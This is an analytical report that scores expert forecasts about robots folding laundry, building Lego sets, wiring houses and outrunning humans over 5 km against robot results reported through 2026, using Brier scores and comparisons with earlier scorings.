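Sunday then put Memo into 20 homes in the autumn of 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that the robots did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments over several weeks, with no hardware failures, and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. If they folded at the same speed as in the earlier test, that would be about 72 hours of folding, with about nine minutes of remote control. The 99.8% figure would also count any time a robot spent folding badly on its own, so it is not a success rate.

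A robot that works well in a familiar room may do badly elsewhere. Sunday tested a version of its model without the broad early training on recordings of people. That version succeeded in 96% of trials in settings like those it had practised in, but only 14% in new ones. The full version succeeded in every trial in both. Each figure comes from 50 trials. A video of a robot folding one shirt on one table is therefore weak evidence about the laundry item, even if the robot never fails in that room.

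Physical Intelligence has similar but less extensive results. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, used two fixed arms with simple two-fingered grippers. In a new home, the robot folded unfamiliar items for more than two hours without interruption. Its success rate was above 90% for T-shirts and shorts but lower for a more varied set of clothes. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, gives the company's figures as 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Shirts had to be buttoned before the robot could fold them.

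Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's next model, a single general one, did as well as models trained separately for each task. The model also enabled a new type of robot to fold laundry, although the training data included no folding by that robot.

Robots at paying customers' sites have needed more help. Physical Intelligence worked with Weave on a laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners, and RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that it ran without human control 92% of the time. According to Physical Intelligence, adding Weave's data to the early training halved the number of times a person had to step in during a full load. Some home robots depend on people much more. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset controls 1X's Neo when it attempts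 laundry, so those attempts would not count for the survey item.

The longest unbroken runs are on flat, uniform cloth. A robot from the French company Gobano folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate. A Dyna Robotics robot folded napkins for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robots have also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. These runs show that the machines can work for a whole shift, but they provide little evidence about how well the machines handle clothes with sleeves and collars.

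#### Speed

There seems to be no good measurement of how fast the median clothing store employee folds. The clothing chain Uniqlo's standard is one stack of seven items a minute, or 420 an hour, according to Washingtonian's *The Secret Behind Uniqlo’s PERFECT Folded Shirt Stacks* (2016). A Uniqlo store supervisor gave The World (2014) the same rate for button-down shirts. This is a company target rather than a median, and Uniqlo's factory steams creases into the clothes to mark the folds.

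Mr. Print, a company that sells to T-shirt printers, gives a slower estimate of 15 to 20 seconds for a typical worker to fold a garment well, or about 200 T-shirts an hour. That is probably closer to an ordinary employee's speed, though printers fold new shirts rather than pulling them out of a tangled pile.

The table compares both figures with the robots' speeds on clothes. The Memo figures use the average time per successful fold, which includes picking up the garment, retrying and stacking. The Dyna figure comes from Rivière and Denain.

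| Robot and clothes | Items per hour | Share of 200 an hour | Share of 420 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna, shirts of various sizes and fabrics | About 40 | 20% | 10% |
| Memo, all nine garment types | About 26 | 13% | 6% |
| Memo, shorts only | About 45 | 23% | 11% |
| Memo, thin long-sleeved tops only | About 20 | 10% | 5% |

The fastest of these robots takes five times as long to fold a shirt as the printing worker and about ten times as long as Uniqlo's standard allows. The human figures are rough, but Dyna's robot would match the median employee only if that employee took 90 seconds per shirt. That seems far too slow for someone who folds clothes for a living, even with a badly crumpled pile.

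Rivière and Denain estimate that robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure take about five times as long as a person to fold towels. Physical Intelligence's robot takes at least ten times as long as a person with jeans and about twenty times as long with an inside-out T-shirt.

Academic tests also allow much more time than a shop would. *χ0* (2026) gives a robot up to three minutes to flatten and fold a T-shirt, and *DeMaVLA* (2026) allows five minutes for a shirt, skirt, towel or pair of trousers. Some research robots are still unreliable as well as slow. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), a robot folded trousers in 14 of 20 trials. It completed the first fold in 18 trials, and most of the failures came at the second fold.

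Robots come closest to human speed on flat cloth. Gobano's robot folded towels at 68% of a human worker's rate. Dyna's robot reportedly folded napkins at about 60% of human speed, but that comparison looks generous to the robot. It folded a little over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about 35 an hour, so the person in the comparison would have folded only about one a minute. The fold may have been elaborate, but a count of items per hour is still more informative than a percentage of "human speed".

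#### Could a leading lab close the gap within a year?

The item requires only that a leading lab could do the task within a year, so a fivefold gap today does not show that the item is unmet. The best reason to think a lab could close the gap is that robots can learn to work faster through practice.

Amin and colleagues first train a separate model to estimate how much longer a task will take from any given moment. They use its estimates to label each of the robot's actions as better or worse than expected. Every passing moment counts as a small penalty, so actions that help finish the task sooner are rated better. They then train the robot's main model on both kinds of action, with their labels, and instruct it to produce the better kind when the robot is working.

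This practice more than doubled the number of successful folds per hour on varied laundry. On T-shirts, two rounds of practice without human corrections raised the rate by about 50%. Closing a fivefold gap would take more than two doublings, and closing a tenfold gap more than three. Several doublings in a year are possible, but the early ones are probably the easiest because they come from removing hesitation and failed grasps. The training still needs people to judge the results and reset the clothes.

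The more natural comparison is between one robot and one employee. Five of Dyna's robots together would fold about 200 shirts an hour, and the survey sets no limit on cost, so laundry is probably feasible already if a group of robots may compete with one employee. But "as fast" would then exclude almost nothing, because enough slow machines can match any rate.

Robots have therefore not been shown to meet the laundry condition, mainly because of their speed. Their folding quality has yet to be properly compared with that of shop employees, but Memo's results suggest that robots are much closer on quality than on speed.

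### Lego

Researchers have been building Lego models with robot arms for several years, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University has done some of the most relevant work. Its robots build with real bricks, but the models are simpler than most Lego sets, and the robots get more help from their surroundings than the survey item seems to allow.

#### How the two-armed system works

*Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (2025) is mainly about software that designs brick models from written descriptions, but it also describes how two robot arms build them. The arms are standard industrial ones with force sensors and a tool on the end for handling bricks. They stand on either side of a baseplate that initially holds the loose bricks.

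The software starts with a list of bricks and their positions. It takes the finished model apart one brick at a time in simulation, then reverses the sequence to get a building order. It accepts an order only if three conditions hold at every step.

- The partly built model stands up by itself.
- It stays standing while the robot pushes on it.
- The robot can physically make the movement.

Another program then divides the steps between the two arms and plans their movements so that they don't collide. The force sensors let the arms correct small errors as they press the bricks together.

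This is a sensible way to build a model, but the computer is given every brick's exact position, so the robot doesn't have to interpret the pictures in an instruction booklet.

#### Success rates

An earlier version of the two-armed system often failed partway through a build. *Prompt-to-Product* (2025) tested that version on three designs, and the system had to restart the whole build after any failure.

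| Design | Successful builds | Average number of bricks placed without a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Faucet | 1 of 5 | 9.2 |
| Fish | 0 of 5 | 7.8 |
| Vessel | 1 of 3 | 33.7 |

The newer system in the same paper, Brickmatic, used cameras to check its work and built all three designs on the first attempt. That is a large improvement, though three designs are too few to estimate how often it would fail on others.

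Checking matters because small errors add up over a long build. If a robot places each brick correctly with probability p, and one failure ruins the model, its chance of finishing n bricks is pⁿ. A robot that is right 97% of the time would finish a 100-brick model only about 5% of the time. If it could notice and fix 95% of its mistakes, the chance would rise to about 86%, but for a 1,000-brick set it would be only about 22%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a robot that can build a small model may fail on a large set.

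*Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) looked at why long two-armed builds fail. A major cause was that the robot didn't detect when it had failed to pick up or release a brick. The researchers added a camera in the robot's finger and trained a program to tell from the pictures whether the robot was holding the brick. This kind of check is useful for any set, but it deals only with picking and placing, so it would not help a robot thread a string or apply a sticker.

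In other recent tests, robots did well on simple brick builds and worse on complicated ones. In *WorkBenchMark* (2026), a real robot completed nine of ten tasks at each of the two easiest levels and seven of ten at the third. With only ten tasks, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The paper also tested general robot models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements. This approach did very well on laundry but is not yet the best one for bricks. In simulation, the models' performance fell more sharply than the structured system's as the builds became more complex.

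*BrickCraft-Duo* (September 2026) describes a robot that builds Lego models with two arms. Pressing a brick onto an overhang can tip or break the model, so one arm supports the structure while the other presses. The robot learns short skills from demonstrations and combines them into longer sequences. The experiments used Duplo, Lego's large bricks for young children, in only two sizes and four colours.

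#### How far this is from any set

Lego sets contain wheels, hinges, gears, figures, flexible hoses and decorated parts as well as rectangular bricks. Some pieces go inside a model where a camera can't see them, and some have to be twisted into place with two hands. Stacking two sizes of Duplo brick tests only a small part of what a robot needs to do to build an ordinary set.

The brick-handling tool might also break the item's rule against specialised hardware. This hardly matters yet, because no robot has shown that it can build whatever set it is given, even with such a tool.

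Lego may be closer than these results suggest. The item has no time limit, so the slowness that rules out laundry is acceptable. AI models that are good at interpreting images might be able to follow the instruction booklet. Most of the evidence comes from small academic projects, whereas the survey question is about what one of the world's best-resourced labs could do in a year. No such lab has demonstrated the task, but this is only weak evidence that they couldn't do it, since a robot that builds Lego sets has little commercial value.

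Furniture assembly gives some idea of how robots handle varied parts and a long series of steps. Rivière and Denain put assembling IKEA furniture in their lowest category, "early research stage". In the closest demonstration they found, a robot held planks of one type in place while a person did all the screwing. Furniture has fewer parts than most Lego sets, but assembling it takes more force and requires tools.

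The Lego task has also not been shown to be feasible. The main obstacle is that the robot must be able to build any set, so a lab would have to go from a few brick shapes to the whole range of Lego parts within a year. If the task were to build one simple set and allowed a digital building plan, it would probably be feasible already.

### House wiring

There seems to be no public demonstration of a robot wiring a house, or even a room. This alone is weak evidence that robots couldn't do it, because few labs have a reason to try. A better approach is to divide the job into steps and look at what robots can do in each.

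| Step | Closest thing a robot has done | Done on a building site? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning where cables run | Followed a digital building plan | No known example of a robot making the plan |
| Drilling | Drilled concrete at planned positions | Yes |
| Fixing supports | Inserted anchor bolts and attached supports | Bolts yes, with people attaching brackets in one system |
| Pulling cable | Guided one cable through fixed points | No known example |
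| Fitting boxes for switches and sockets | Nothing close | No known example |
| Connecting wires | Pushed plugs into sockets | No known example |
| Testing | Nothing close | No known example |

#### Planning, drilling and fixing

Planning is probably the easiest step for AI because it involves no physical work. The robot would have to decide where to put sockets and switches, choose cables, divide the house into circuits and follow local regulations. Current AI models could probably do much of this from the house plans. But the plans would not show an unexpected pipe or beam, so the robot would also need to inspect the building and revise its plan without asking anyone.

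Drilling is the step with the most evidence from construction. *Dual-Arm Construction Robot for Automatic Fixation of Structural Parts to Concrete Surfaces* (2024) describes earlier machines that do parts of this work. One, an arm on a tracked vehicle, drills holes at positions taken from a digital model of the building. Another drills holes in the walls of lift shafts and inserts bolts, and people then attach the brackets.

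The paper's own robot has two arms so that it can do the whole job of attaching a support to concrete. These supports carry electrical systems, pipes and other equipment. Drilling into concrete pushes back hard on a robot, so the researchers designed tools that reduce this force and let a smaller robot work in a narrow space. The survey item doesn't restrict hardware, so special tools are allowed.

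This is real progress towards electrical installation, but in a different kind of building. Many new houses have wooden frames, and the electrician drills through a row of studs to run a cable through them. This takes less force than drilling into concrete, but getting the robot between the studs, up to the ceiling and over the debris on the floor may be harder.

#### Pulling and connecting cable

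Handling the cable is the least developed part of wiring a house. A cable bends, twists and springs back, so its position depends on everything the robot has done to it.

*Industrial Cabling in Constrained Environments* (2024) shows how a robot can route a short cable. The robot plugs in one end, which fixes it in a known place. It then closes its gripper loosely around the cable beside the plug and slides along to the first routing point. There it grips tightly, presses the cable into place, then loosens its grip and moves on to the next point. The robot never lets go of the cable, so it doesn't have to search for it.

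The same idea might work for part of a house, but a house has long cables that must go through holes, around corners and between floors. A robot cannot slide its gripper through a hole in a stud, so for every circuit it would have to push the cable through, find the end on the other side and pull it without damaging the insulation.

Robots have become better at connecting things, mostly at pushing plugs into sockets. Rivière and Denain describe several examples. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 inserted and removed power, USB and network cables at the front of a computer. Another robot inserted four types of rigid connector with a 100% success rate, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and reports 99% reliability at human speed.

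The CATL example is the most impressive, because flexible cables are much harder to control than rigid plugs. But a factory can present the same battery pack in the same position thousands of times. House wiring mostly involves bare wires rather than plugs, so a robot would have to cut the cable, remove the outer covering, strip each wire to the right length without nicking the metal, and secure it in a terminal inside a small box.

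One of Rivière and Denain's tests was a much easier wiring task, in which a robot must connect at least three cables inside a desktop computer so that the computer works. As of February 2026, they knew of no robot that had attempted the full task, and they classed it as having "significant limits in lab". The main difficulties were working in a cramped space and guiding flexible cables through it. Wiring an electrical box behind a wall opening involves both, and a house has dozens of these boxes.

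#### Boxes, testing and the whole job

Fitting an empty box to an open wooden frame is probably one of the easier steps, since it only requires holding a light object in place and driving a couple of screws or nails. A lab could perhaps automate it within a year. Part of the testing also looks manageable, because the measurements are electrical and a computer can interpret them. Finding and repairing a fault is harder, and may mean opening a box and redoing the connections.

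Robots would also have to combine the steps of wiring a house. Rivière and Denain found that most robots on construction sites do only one job, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. A lab could use several machines for the wiring item, but they would have to move through the house, hand over work and recover from each other's mistakes without human input. If a person freed a snagged cable even once, the robots would not meet that condition.

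Success within a year would be much more plausible if a lab designed the house for its robots, with straight cable channels and connectors that click together, but respondents probably did not have such a house in mind.

No robot has been shown to wire an ordinary new house. The deciding requirement is that the robot do the physical installation without human input, and the main obstacles are pulling and connecting the cables. Labs have worked on handling flexible cables for years, yet robots still struggle with it in much simpler settings, so the case against feasibility is stronger than the lack of a demonstration alone would suggest.

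## Whether a humanoid robot has outrun the fastest people

The footrace is the only physical task in the surveys that a robot has achieved. On 19 April 2026 a two-legged robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, steered itself through a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than six minutes faster than the human world record. The survey task is a 5 km race, which no robot this fast seems to have run separately, but the half-marathon margin is large enough to make the comparison reliable.

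### The time to beat

The men's 5 km road record still appears to be 12:49, which Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set in 2021. In 2026, Jimmy Gressier of France ran 12:51, and then in September Dawit Seare of Eritrea won the world title in 12:56, according to World Athletics' *Seare outkicks Ingebrigtsen to claim world 5km title in Copenhagen* (2026).

A time of 12:49 for 5 km is about 2 minutes 34 seconds per kilometre. At that pace, a half-marathon (21.1 km) would take about 54:05, which no human has managed. World Athletics' *Ratified* gives the official record as 56:51, which Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia ran in August 2026, and the previous record, from March, as 57:20. Any robot that finishes a half-marathon in less than 54:05 is therefore faster on average than the best human over 5 km, despite running more than four times as far.

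### The Beijing half-marathons

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, and only six of the 21 robots finished. Several stumbled, careered out of control or lay down at the starting line, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout the race and that every finisher took more than two and a half hours. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, ran at a slow jogging pace.

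A year later, 112 teams entered. The first four robots in the table below all ran faster than the pace of the human 5 km record. Most of the times come from the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), which took them from the organisers and Chinese state media.

| Runner | Half-marathon time | Pace per km | 5 km at that pace | Steering |
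|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honor robot, first across the line, 2026 | 48:19 | 2:17 | 11:27 | Remote control |
| Lightning, champion, 2026 | 50:26 | 2:23 | 11:57 | Autonomous |
| Honor robot, runner-up, 2026 | About 51 minutes | 2:25 | 12:05 | Autonomous |
| Honor robot, next runner-up, 2026 | About 53 minutes | 2:31 | 12:34 | Autonomous |
| Tiangong Ultra, winner, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 7:37 | 38:05 | Operators gave guidance |
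| Kejelcha, human record | 56:51 | 2:42 | 13:28 | – |

The remote-controlled robot crossed the line first but did not win, because the scoring rules favoured robots that navigated for themselves, as about 40% did. The human runners had a parallel lane, and the fastest took 1:07:47, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). So Lightning did not race against the world's fastest people, and the survey item can be settled only by comparing robot times with their records.

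Lightning crashed into a barricade near the finish and fell, and its handlers had to set it upright, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). Another robot fell at the start line. Support crews followed all the robots along a course that the teams had mapped and rehearsed.

It is unclear whether Lightning's handlers changed its battery during the race, but this matters little for a 5 km item. Even with three changes, at least one of the four charges would have lasted more than 5 km. The handlers also put the same robot back on its feet after the fall rather than sending in a replacement.

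### Track races and a run in Antarctica

Robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing, had a similar jump in speed between 2025 and 2026. The robot times here are from *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026).

| Distance | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
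| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |

The 1,500 m result is most relevant to the race item because it is the longest of the three. The winner averaged about 10.6 metres per second, slightly more than Usain Bolt averaged in the 100 m world record. China Daily's *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that the next two robots finished in almost exactly two and a half minutes, so the result was not a fluke by a single machine.

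None of these track races could satisfy the item, because it requires 5 km of city streets and the games took place in an indoor skating arena. Zhang, Tao and Sun describe a general move from remote control to autonomy in the running events, but operators may still have steered some of the robots.

The rest of the field was much less impressive than the winners. AFP's *Humanoid robots outpace human records at World Robot Games in Beijing* (2026) describes robots that failed to start, collapsed right after the start signal or walked briskly around the track. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Tiangong robot in the 400 m tripped over a rival lying on the track but kept its balance and finished in 38.15 seconds. Two days later, a robot ran 100 m in 8.86 seconds, hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its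 waist, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

In a more recent attempt, outside a prepared course, a humanoid called Qestr started an ultramarathon in Antarctica with 25 people on 8 November 2026 and ran out of battery after about 3 km, according to 新京报's *国际｜人形机器人南极马拉松首秀，穿羽绒服跑3公里后耗尽电量* (2026). The temperature fell as low as −24 °C, and the robot wore an insulated coat. The run is little evidence of what the fastest robots can do in a city, but it shows that a fast time in Beijing does not carry over to every place a person can run.

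### What changed in the machines

Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors could already power short runs, but that cooling was the bottleneck on longer ones. Honor adapted a liquid-cooling system from its phones. The system pumps more than four litres a minute, according to The Next Web.

The legs also changed. Lightning's are about 95 cm long, and Honor modelled them on those of elite runners. Ding points out that the fastest robots have huge motors at the hips and knees but very light shins and feet. A runner loses energy every time a foot hits the ground, and loses less with a lighter foot. The arms are small, with just enough weight to balance the legs' movement.

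Sprinting needs a lot of power at once. The Tiangong team's technical director told Sun and colleagues that the joints had gained torque (turning force) and speed, and that this made reliable circuit boards and fast battery discharge more important.

The software that controls the legs seems to have changed less. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A program tries different ways of moving the joints of a simulated robot. It gains points when the robot runs well and loses points when the robot falls, and over many attempts it shifts towards the movements that score best. The engineers then transfer the trained program to the real robot.

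Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, ran 5 km outdoors in 2021 with a controller trained this way. Alan Fern, who helped build it, thinks Lightning probably uses the same technique. He sees no scientific advance in the 2026 race and credits "good old-fashioned engineering and investment".

Training in simulation can produce a gait that nobody planned. Engineers first gave Tien Kung Omni, a smaller robot, a human-style arm swing, but during training it drifted towards running with its hands near its face, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). Swinging its arms quickly would have overheated the shoulder joints and used more energy, so the posture helped the robot last for 400 m. It won its final in 45.66 seconds.

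### Whether the item is met

Lightning's half-marathon meets the race item. *Robot Competes in a Half Marathon* (Price, 2026) reports that entrants had to be bipedal, and the race took place on the streets of Beijing. The remaining doubts are about the distance, the course and the robot's autonomy.

#### Distance

Lightning's average pace would give a 5 km time of 11:57, 52 seconds faster than the record. Its pace may have varied, but the half-marathon consists of four consecutive 5 km stretches and about 1.1 km more. Lightning covered those four stretches in less than 50:26, so it ran at least one of them in less than 12:37, at least 12 seconds faster than the record. The robot may have started that stretch at full speed, but a standing start should add only a few seconds.

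Lightning's pace would still be faster than that of the human 5 km record unless a measuring error had made the course more than 1.4 km too short. A 5 km race should also be easier for a robot than a half-marathon, because the motors have less time to overheat.

#### The street course

The robot has met the condition if "city streets" means closed roads in a city, where the best human runners set their records. If it means unfamiliar streets with traffic and pedestrians, no robot has come close.

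Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, prefers something like the second standard. He called the Beijing race a "stupid publicity stunt" because the robots ran on a mapped course, away from people, and showed nothing about safety. These are good reasons to doubt that Lightning is useful, but they don't affect whether it met the item, which sets no such conditions. A human who set a record on a closed course would still hold it.

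#### Autonomy

The verdict is the same whether a judge allows remote control and uses the 48:19 run, or rules it out and uses Lightning's 50:26. Fern accepts that following a known route "does meet the definition of autonomy for that particular task", and compares it to a car that can stay in its lane.

The handlers' help after the fall is a more serious problem, because a runner has to get up unaided. A strict judge might disqualify Lightning from the half-marathon for it. But the fall came near the end, long after the robot had run 5 km. The two autonomous runners-up also beat the pace of the 5 km record, so the result does not depend on Lightning alone.

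The item was therefore met by 19 April 2026. Under the surveys' definition, the task was already feasible by April 2025.

### Why running came before folding

Respondents in all three ESPAI surveys expected robots to fold laundry before they won the race, but the reverse happened. The race was less difficult than its higher human standard suggests, because muscles and lungs limit how fast people can run, while engineers can fit a robot with stronger motors. Folding laundry involves problems that stronger motors do not solve, such as finding the sleeve of a crumpled shirt.

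Running also repeats one motion thousands of times. A controller that learns a good stride has learned most of what the race requires, and it can correct a slightly bad step with the next one. Folding a shirt takes a series of different movements, and a mistake in the first fold can spoil the rest.

A robot running on a clear road touches little except the ground, which barely changes shape. That makes the contact fairly easy to simulate, so the robot can do most of its practice in a computer. Cloth is much harder to simulate, so practice in a computer helps less with folding laundry.

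The relay at the 2026 games gives a rough idea of how much time even a little handling adds. Four runs at the best 100 m speed would take about 35 seconds, but the winning 4 × 100 m team took 4:11.44, and no other team both completed the race and reached the final. A team member told Zhang, Tao and Sun that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges. The robots probably also lost some time avoiding collisions on a track only 2.1 metres wide. Still, a baton is far easier to handle than a pile of clothes, because it is a single rigid object whose shape the engineers know in advance.

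A race also has a single measure of success, the finishing time. A computer can time a simulated run by itself, whereas somebody has to decide whether a shirt is neatly folded. Engineers can also see at once from the time whether a new motor or foot is an improvement, and rival companies have something obvious to compete over.

These advantages help a robot run fast on a clear course, but they shrink when it has to move among people. Jonathan Hurst, who built Cassie with Fern and later co-founded Agility Robotics, told Scientific American that the company had spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to work safely in a warehouse.

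## Scoring the forecasts against what happened

The 2016 survey's first forecasts for robots could be properly scored in mid-2026, ten years later. Going by the median responses, people who estimated years had given laundry a 90% chance of being feasible by then, and Lego and the race a 50% chance each. Of the three, only the race has clearly happened.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

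(p − o)²,

where p is the probability given and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For several forecasts it is the average, and lower is better. Giving 90% to something that happens costs 0.01, and giving 90% to something that doesn't costs 0.81. A forecast of 50% costs 0.25 either way.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating or hedging. If someone believes the chance is q but reports p, their expected score is

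q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p equals q. An honest forecaster then expects to score q(1 − q), or 0.09 for a belief of 90% and 0.25 for a belief of 50%.

Survey respondents forecast dates, so a scorer has to choose a cut-off date, find the forecast probability that the task would be feasible by then, and check whether it was. The choice of cut-off can change the result completely, as the median responses for laundry show.

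| Cut-off | Years after the survey | Probability given | Score if laundry was not feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | 2 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Late 2021 | 5.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Mid-2026 | 10 | 90% | 0.81 |

### Levermore's scoring

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, using a cut-off of 5.5 years and allowing one more year for a lab to do the task in public. The scoring covered only the fixed-probabilities framing, because the shortest period in the other framing, ten years, had not ended.

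The median responses give only three points for each item, so Levermore rounded down to the last point whose date had passed, or up to 10% if none had. The race had a 10% chance at five years and 50% at ten, so it counted as 10%. Rounding down makes the forecasts look more cautious than they were. A straight line between the two points would give 14% at 5.5 years.

Levermore judged that AI had done ten of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.33 that randomly chosen probabilities would score on average. Multiplying all the forecast times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both figures), and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Levermore concluded that the experts had done a fairly good job.

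That seems a little generous. A forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have given every item 28% and scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. The randomly reshuffled forecasts scored much worse, at 0.31, but that shuffle was unlucky. The average over all possible shuffles, under the same rounding rule, is about 0.27.

Levermore judged all three physical items unmet and concluded that robotics had advanced more slowly than forecast. The scores for those items only weakly support that conclusion.

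| Item | Probability at 5.5 years, rounded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 50% | 0.25 |
| Lego | 10% | 0.01 |
| Race | 10% | 0.01 |

The average penalty for the three items is 0.09, much better than for the whole list. If the items were independent, their forecast probabilities would imply a 40% chance that none would be feasible by the cut-off, so it was not very surprising that none was feasible in 2023. About 70% of the whole list's penalty came from six software tasks, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python code, which AI had done although the rounded forecasts gave each only a 10% chance.

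### Alexander's scoring

In June 2023, Alexander used a simpler rule, comparing the year AI did each task with the year in which the median response reached 50%. Judges helped him decide whether AI had done each task. By his count, the 2016 respondents put six tasks too early and six too late. He called their accuracy "mind-boggling" and took the even split to show that they had no consistent bias.

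The dates in his table suggest a slightly different count. Six tasks were achieved at least four years sooner than forecast. Five, including laundry, were overdue, and three more were achieved between six months and a year late, so eight forecasts were too early.

Alexander also checked whether outcomes fell between the 10% and 90% years and found only one miss, Angry Birds, which respondents had been 90% sure AI would have mastered by then. Laundry could still fall within its range, because its 90% year was 2026.

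He was much harsher about the 2022 answers. AI had done nine tasks earlier than the median response predicted, and none on time or late. But this comparison was unfair because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so any task AI had done by June 2023 would count as early.

His other evidence is stronger. Respondents in 2022 predicted that some tasks AI had already done were still years away. The judges also ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, had achieved five new tasks that the median responses had put between four and ten years away.

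The forecasts for the race fit Alexander's contrast between the two surveys. The 2016 median was 2026, about a year or more after the task became feasible, while the 2022 median was 2032, at least six years too late.

### Where the verdicts differed

Alexander counted 11 tasks as done and Levermore counted ten. They disagreed only about the school history essay, which Alexander dated to 2023.

In the comments on a copy of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, one reader objected that teachers were already seeing suspiciously good work from students who used ChatGPT. Levermore replied that if an essay written entirely by ChatGPT had received high marks, somebody would probably have said so publicly. One history teacher had given two such essays 9 out of 20 or lower, and another, a friend of a different reader, gave one 5 out of 9. Levermore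 later thought that GPT-4 met the standard but did not change the score, which would have risen from 0.21 to about 0.24 if the essay had been counted as done.

Levermore changed two other verdicts two days after publication, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole increase came from changing the item on explaining moves in a computer game from unmet to met, because respondents had given it only a 10% chance. Changing the StarCraft verdict made no difference because its forecast was 50%, which scores the same either way.

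Readers also questioned whether AI had done some tasks in the way the survey required. In the Python item, for example, the system is given only a specification of a sorted list and examples of lists being sorted. A language model trained on public code has probably seen a sorting program too, which would break the rule only if "given" includes the training data.

### The three physical items after ten years

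The ten-year cut-off needs no rounding because each of the three physical items has a median response that falls exactly on it. It also allows the scoring to include the fixed-years answers. AI Impacts published the medians for both framings.

| Item | Framing | Probability by mid-2026 | Score if feasible | Score if not feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Fixed-probabilities | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
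| Laundry | Fixed-years | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Lego | Fixed-probabilities | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lego | Fixed-years | 57.5% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Race | Fixed-probabilities | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Race | Fixed-years | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the race was feasible by mid-2026 but laundry and Lego were not, the average score is 0.44 for respondents who estimated years (the fixed-probabilities framing) and 0.37 for those who estimated probabilities (the fixed-years framing). Both are worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. The first group scored worst on laundry, and the second scored worst on the race, which they thought the least likely of the three.

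The 0.81 for laundry is a bad score, but it comes from the median of a very small group. The 2016 aggregate forecast was less confident. Its probability for laundry passed 50% in early 2022 and reached 75% in late 2030, so its score in mid-2026 would be between 0.25 and 0.56.

Laundry is also only one of nine items that the median responses gave a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about one of the nine should fail. Levermore and Alexander both counted four as done by 2023: grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists, answering factual questions and winning at poker. Respondents would look overconfident if laundry and two of the remaining four were not feasible by mid-2026.

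The forecasts for a 50% chance look better. Fifteen items, including Lego and the race, had a median response of exactly ten years. Both scorers counted six of these as done by 2023, and the race brings the total to seven. That is close to half, and some of the other eight may have become feasible since, so these forecasts were about right or somewhat too cautious.

Levermore's test of making the forecasts 1.5 times longer helps show where the physical forecasts went wrong. Under the same rounding rule, it would improve the ten-year score for laundry from 0.81 to 0.25 and for Lego from 0.25 to 0.01, but worsen the score for the race from 0.25 to 0.81. Respondents in 2016 seem to have been too optimistic about how soon robots would handle objects well, but not about how soon they would run fast. This is stronger evidence than Levermore had in 2023 that part of robotics was behind the forecasts,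 though it comes from only three items.

### Forecasts that are not yet due

The 2022 and 2023 forecast dates for an even chance of AI doing the physical tasks all fall after December 2026. The dates below are counted from when people answered the surveys, which was 12 June to 3 August 2022 and 5 to 24 October 2023, according to Grace and colleagues. The 2022 figures are median responses and the 2023 figures are aggregate forecasts.

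| Survey | Item | Years to an even chance | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Laundry and Lego | 5 | Summer 2027 |
| 2022 | Race | 10 | Summer 2032 |
| 2023 | Laundry | Up to about 7 | By about 2030 |
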